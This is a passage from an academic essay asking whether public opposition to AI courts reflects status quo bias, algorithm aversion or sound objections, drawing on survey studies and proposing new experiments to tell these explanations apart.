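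The reversal test does not carry over directly to AI courts. AI systems decide essentially no criminal verdicts on their own, and no country can reduce that share below zero, so there is no opposite change to evaluate. It is also not suspicious to think that zero is the best amount, since most people think the same about torture. Bostrom and Ord also confine the test to judgments about consequences and leave open whether other kinds of moral constraints exist.

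A better version of the test for courts reverses the starting point. Imagine a country where AI courts have tried every defendant for 200 years. A political party proposes replacing them with human courts, which would convict 12 more innocent people and acquit 18 more guilty ones in every thousand trials. Someone who would vote for the change does not prefer human courts merely because they came first. Someone who would vote against it, but also opposes introducing AI courts here, has to explain the difference. She could mention the disruption of changing over, but that happens once, while the wrongful convictions recur every year. She could also say that a court's authority comes from its own country's constitution and customs. This reason consistently supports human courts here and AI courts there, so the test cannot distinguish status quo bias from a sincere concern for public authority.

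Another approach is to ask about a case with no status quo. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked people about a new country that is writing its constitution after a revolution and must decide who will sentence offenders. This was one of 18 scenarios in their surveys, and they did not report the answers to it separately. Across the scenarios, people who had heard more about computers making a certain kind of decision tended to be more willing to let computers make it. The link was significant for 16 of the 18 decisions in one survey but only seven in the next. Personality measures, including empathy and willingness to take risks, did not consistently predict people's preferences.

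Kramer and colleagues then tried to change those preferences, using the example of kidney exchanges, in which patients with unsuitable donors swap donors. When people imagined a trusted authority telling them that computers already coordinated these exchanges, their preferences moved 0.78 points towards computers. When they also imagined being told that nobody yet had enough data to know whether computers did it better, their preferences moved 0.29 points towards humans. People seem to favour an established system largely because they assume it works. If so, some of what looks like status quo bias is an often sensible guess about accuracy.

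### Machines and minds

Bigman and Gray think people dislike machines making moral decisions partly because machines seem to lack minds. In one of their studies, 240 people read that either a state committee or a supercomputer decided whether to release prisoners on parole. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it less permissible for the computer to decide (1.80) than for the committee (3.42). They also thought the computer was less able to think and plan (2.73, against 3.88) and almost unable to feel (1.20, against 3.70). These beliefs statistically accounted for about 60% of the gap in permissibility, and beliefs about thinking accounted for most of that.

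But the comparison favored the committee. It consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, whereas CompNet was a machine that government agencies used for calculations, estimates and decisions. Participants were also told that parole decisions involve the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony. Someone who cared only about expertise, or only about public representation, would have had reason to prefer the committee.

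The aversion persisted in a version of the story about Jason in which the operation succeeds, with people giving the computer 2.71 and the doctor 3.43. Bigman and Gray take this to show that people are not simply assuming that machines will get worse results. But one success is weak evidence of accuracy, since a reckless decision can also turn out well.

If people object because machines seem unfeeling, a machine that seems to have feelings should bother them less. In a further study, participants heard a recording of the computer either describing its emotions in an expressive voice or saying in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised the computer's rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed how permissible people thought it was for the computer to decide. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may also seem eerie, which would cancel out the benefit.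 The test was also weak, because even the expressive computer seemed to have very little feeling. In Watamura's experiment, however, people accepted an empathetic robot judge's sentences as readily as a human's, which suggests that apparent feeling can reduce the objection.

Even if this explanation is correct, it debunks the intuition only if having a mind is irrelevant to judging. Suppose a court owes the robber the attention of someone who can grasp what it is like to be in his position. Then people who object to an AI court because it has no mind are objecting for the right reason, provided they are correct about the AI. A debunker first has to reject that account of what courts owe defendants, which takes a moral argument rather than a psychological one. The debunker has a stronger case if people's beliefs about minds depend on superficial cues, for example if someone drops her objection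 when the same system speaks in a warmer voice.

### The same mistakes under two labels

The loan experiment gives some of the clearest evidence of a double standard, because the analyst and the model made identical predictions. At the end, people rated the model about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst, and they were less willing to have their own bank use it. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to rely on algorithms, even ones that outperform people.

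Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings of the model and the analyst before participants saw the first mistake. Ratings of the model then fell much further than ratings of the analyst among participants who saw only mistakes that rejected women who in fact repaid their loans. Among participants who saw mistakes that affected men and women equally, the difference in how far the ratings fell was not significant.

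It can be reasonable to judge a machine's bias more severely, because a model that rejects one reliable woman will probably reject others like her, while an analyst may just have been careless that day. But by the end, participants had seen both make the same mistakes about the same women, so this reason largely no longer applied. People might apply a similar double standard to an AI court. Its four wrongful convictions could provoke more anger than the human court's sixteen, particularly if the four people convicted had something in common, such as their race.

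If people objected on principle to a machine judging loan applicants, they should have given it lower ratings before it made any mistakes. They did not, which is some evidence that they had no such objection, but the study was too small to rule out a modest gap at that stage. People may also have principles about criminal trials that they do not apply to loans.

### True beliefs with bad origins

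Even if dislike of machines fully explained why people oppose AI courts, they might still be right to oppose them. A child who refuses to swim in a flooded quarry because she thinks monsters live there is still right that it is dangerous, because the water is cold. Showing that the intuition is a bias would remove the support it seemed to provide for human courts, so the case for them would have to rest on other arguments.

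Some of those arguments rest on cases that involve no machine, so algorithm aversion cannot explain people's reactions to them. People object to convicting one of 25 prisoners on statistics, to a judge who adds a year because of someone's accent, and to a judge whom a minister appointed unlawfully. Isaac Taylor's story about Judge Joe is more vulnerable to debunking, because readers who feel that Joe does not really condemn anyone may feel that way partly because his sentences come from a computer program.

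A person may also object to an AI court for two reasons at once, partly because it is unfamiliar and partly because nobody would answer for its mistakes. Evidence of bias does not show that bias is the whole explanation, so researchers need to measure how much opposition remains without it.

### What each ground predicts

If people's reactions reflect one of the reasons for preferring human courts, they should object less to an AI court that meets the demand behind that reason, and they should object to a human who doesn't meet it.

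| Ground | People should object less to an AI court that | People should also object to a human who |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised evidence | relies on evidence from the case itself | convicts on group statistics |
| Reasons | gives reasons that demonstrably drove its decision | decides on a hunch and finds reasons later |
| Condemnation | acquits, or leaves sentencing to a judge | reads out a sentence without any view of the crime |
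| Equality | has no power to convict unless a jury also does | could never be a defendant |
| Public authority | a legislature created by statute | took office unlawfully |
| Answerability | has an official who must answer for its errors | decides in secret and answers to nobody |
| Uncertainty about "better" | leaves disputed moral questions to people | applies one theory of punishment rigidly |

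The most useful existing result is that a brief human review closed the fairness gap. This result fits badly with equality, the demand for reasons and Taylor's account of condemnation, because a brief look at a recommendation would not satisfy any of them. It fits better with answerability and public authority, and with Ryberg's view that Judge Joe can condemn offenders.

The biases predict the same result, because a human reviewer makes the procedure more familiar, adds a mind to it and reassures people who doubt the machine's accuracy. In the surveys by Kramer and colleagues, telling people that humans could override a computer made no significant difference to whether they wanted the computer to decide. This counts somewhat against the answerability explanation, though having the power to override a computer is not the same as reviewing every case.

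The clearest support for the demand for reasons comes from Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters, in which individual explanations greatly reduced the gap. But readers could not check those explanations, so we don't know whether people mind if the reasons they receive are not the real reasons for the decision.

The explanations based on condemnation and on uncertainty about what is "better" both predict a wider gap for a prison sentence than for a camera refund, but the experiments did not clearly find this difference. Wells's bus experiments confirm that people distrust bare statistics even when no machine is involved. That distrust explains opposition to AI courts only if people assume that such courts rely on group statistics, which researchers could check by asking them.

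A ground can be sound even if it doesn't affect anyone's ratings, because surveys measure what moves people, and people can overlook good reasons. But the intuition supports only the grounds that influence it. If public reactions turned out to have nothing to do with equality, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could still defend role-reversibility, but they could not cite widespread unease about AI judges as evidence for it.

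### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A study of the stipulated case would have to make participants believe what it stipulates. Researchers could show them old cases in which DNA later revealed who was guilty, together with the verdicts of a human court and an AI court, and then pay them for correctly estimating how often each court convicts innocent people. People who already like AI are probably readier to believe in the AI court's record, so dropping everyone who still doubted it, as Royzman and colleagues in effect did with students who doubted their story, would leave a sample unusually favourable to AI.

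A better method is to randomly vary how convincing the evidence is. Suppose people who read only a bare claim of accuracy think the AI court is ten percentage points less accurate than the human court, and rate it 0.6 points less fair. Those who see the DNA cases think it is four percentage points less accurate and rate it 0.45 points less fair. Each percentage point of doubt then goes with a fairness rating 0.025 points lower. If that relationship stays the same until doubt reaches zero, people with no doubts would still rate the AI court 0.35 points less fair. That remainder would be the part of the intuition that concerns the stipulated case. The calculation also assumes that the DNA cases affect fairness ratings only by changing beliefs about accuracy. Bigman and Gray came closest to this design when they disclosed the success rates of the doctor and the computer.

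The next step would be to find out what explains the remainder, by asking people about several equally accurate judges:

| Judge | Decides for reasons | Could be a defendant | Is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen who weighs the evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| A citizen who reads out an oracle's verdict | No | Yes | No |
| A Martian who weighs the evidence | Yes | No | No |
| An AI court | Disputed | No | Yes |

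The Martian judge in this comparison understands the law and applies it, unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi's Martian, who predicts where the ink will land. If people merely dislike machines, they should object only to the AI court. If they want a judge who decides for reasons, they should accept the Martian and object to the citizen who obeys the oracle. If they want to be judged by an equal, they should object to the Martian too. A low rating for the Martian might only reflect suspicion of outsiders, so researchers should include a human judge from a distant country as a comparison.

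The oracle could be a computer or a panel of retired judges who send their verdict in a sealed envelope. People who objected only to the computer would be reacting to the machine, but equal objections to both would mean they were reacting to the judge not deciding the case. The experiments on hybrid procedures tested something close to the computer version and found that people hardly minded, but they did not include a panel of human experts for comparison.

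Survey participants also lose no money by preferring a human judge. Researchers could give people a test on which they could cheat, then have a human or an AI judge decide from the evidence whether each person did. Anyone judged honest would receive a £100 bonus. Participants would choose their judge in advance, knowing that the human wrongly condemns 4% of honest people and the AI 1%, so choosing the human would cost an honest participant £3 on average. Varying the bonus would show how much people are willing to pay for a human judge. Cheats would need to be analysed separately, because they would have a different reason to choose the human, who lets more of them off. When Chugunova and Luhan let people choose who would divide real money among them, most chose the algorithm, but nobody in that experiment faced an accusation.

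As courts introduce AI, researchers could survey people in a region before its courts adopt a system and again five years later, and compare them with people in a similar region that did not adopt one. If status quo bias is the main cause of opposition, opposition should fade as the system becomes familiar, even if people learn nothing new about how well it works. The results from Kramer and colleagues give some reason to expect this, although reading a short article about kidney exchanges is much less exposure than living for years under a court that uses AI.

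Opposition could fade even if the objection were sound, because people also get used to injustice. Researchers would need to look at who changed their minds. If opposition faded mainly among people who had learned the court's error rates, they had probably been worried about mistakes. If it faded just as much among people who knew nothing about the court's record, familiarity would be the better explanation. And if former defendants, including those who admitted their guilt, kept objecting after everyone else had stopped, researchers should ask them what they thought the court had failed to give them.
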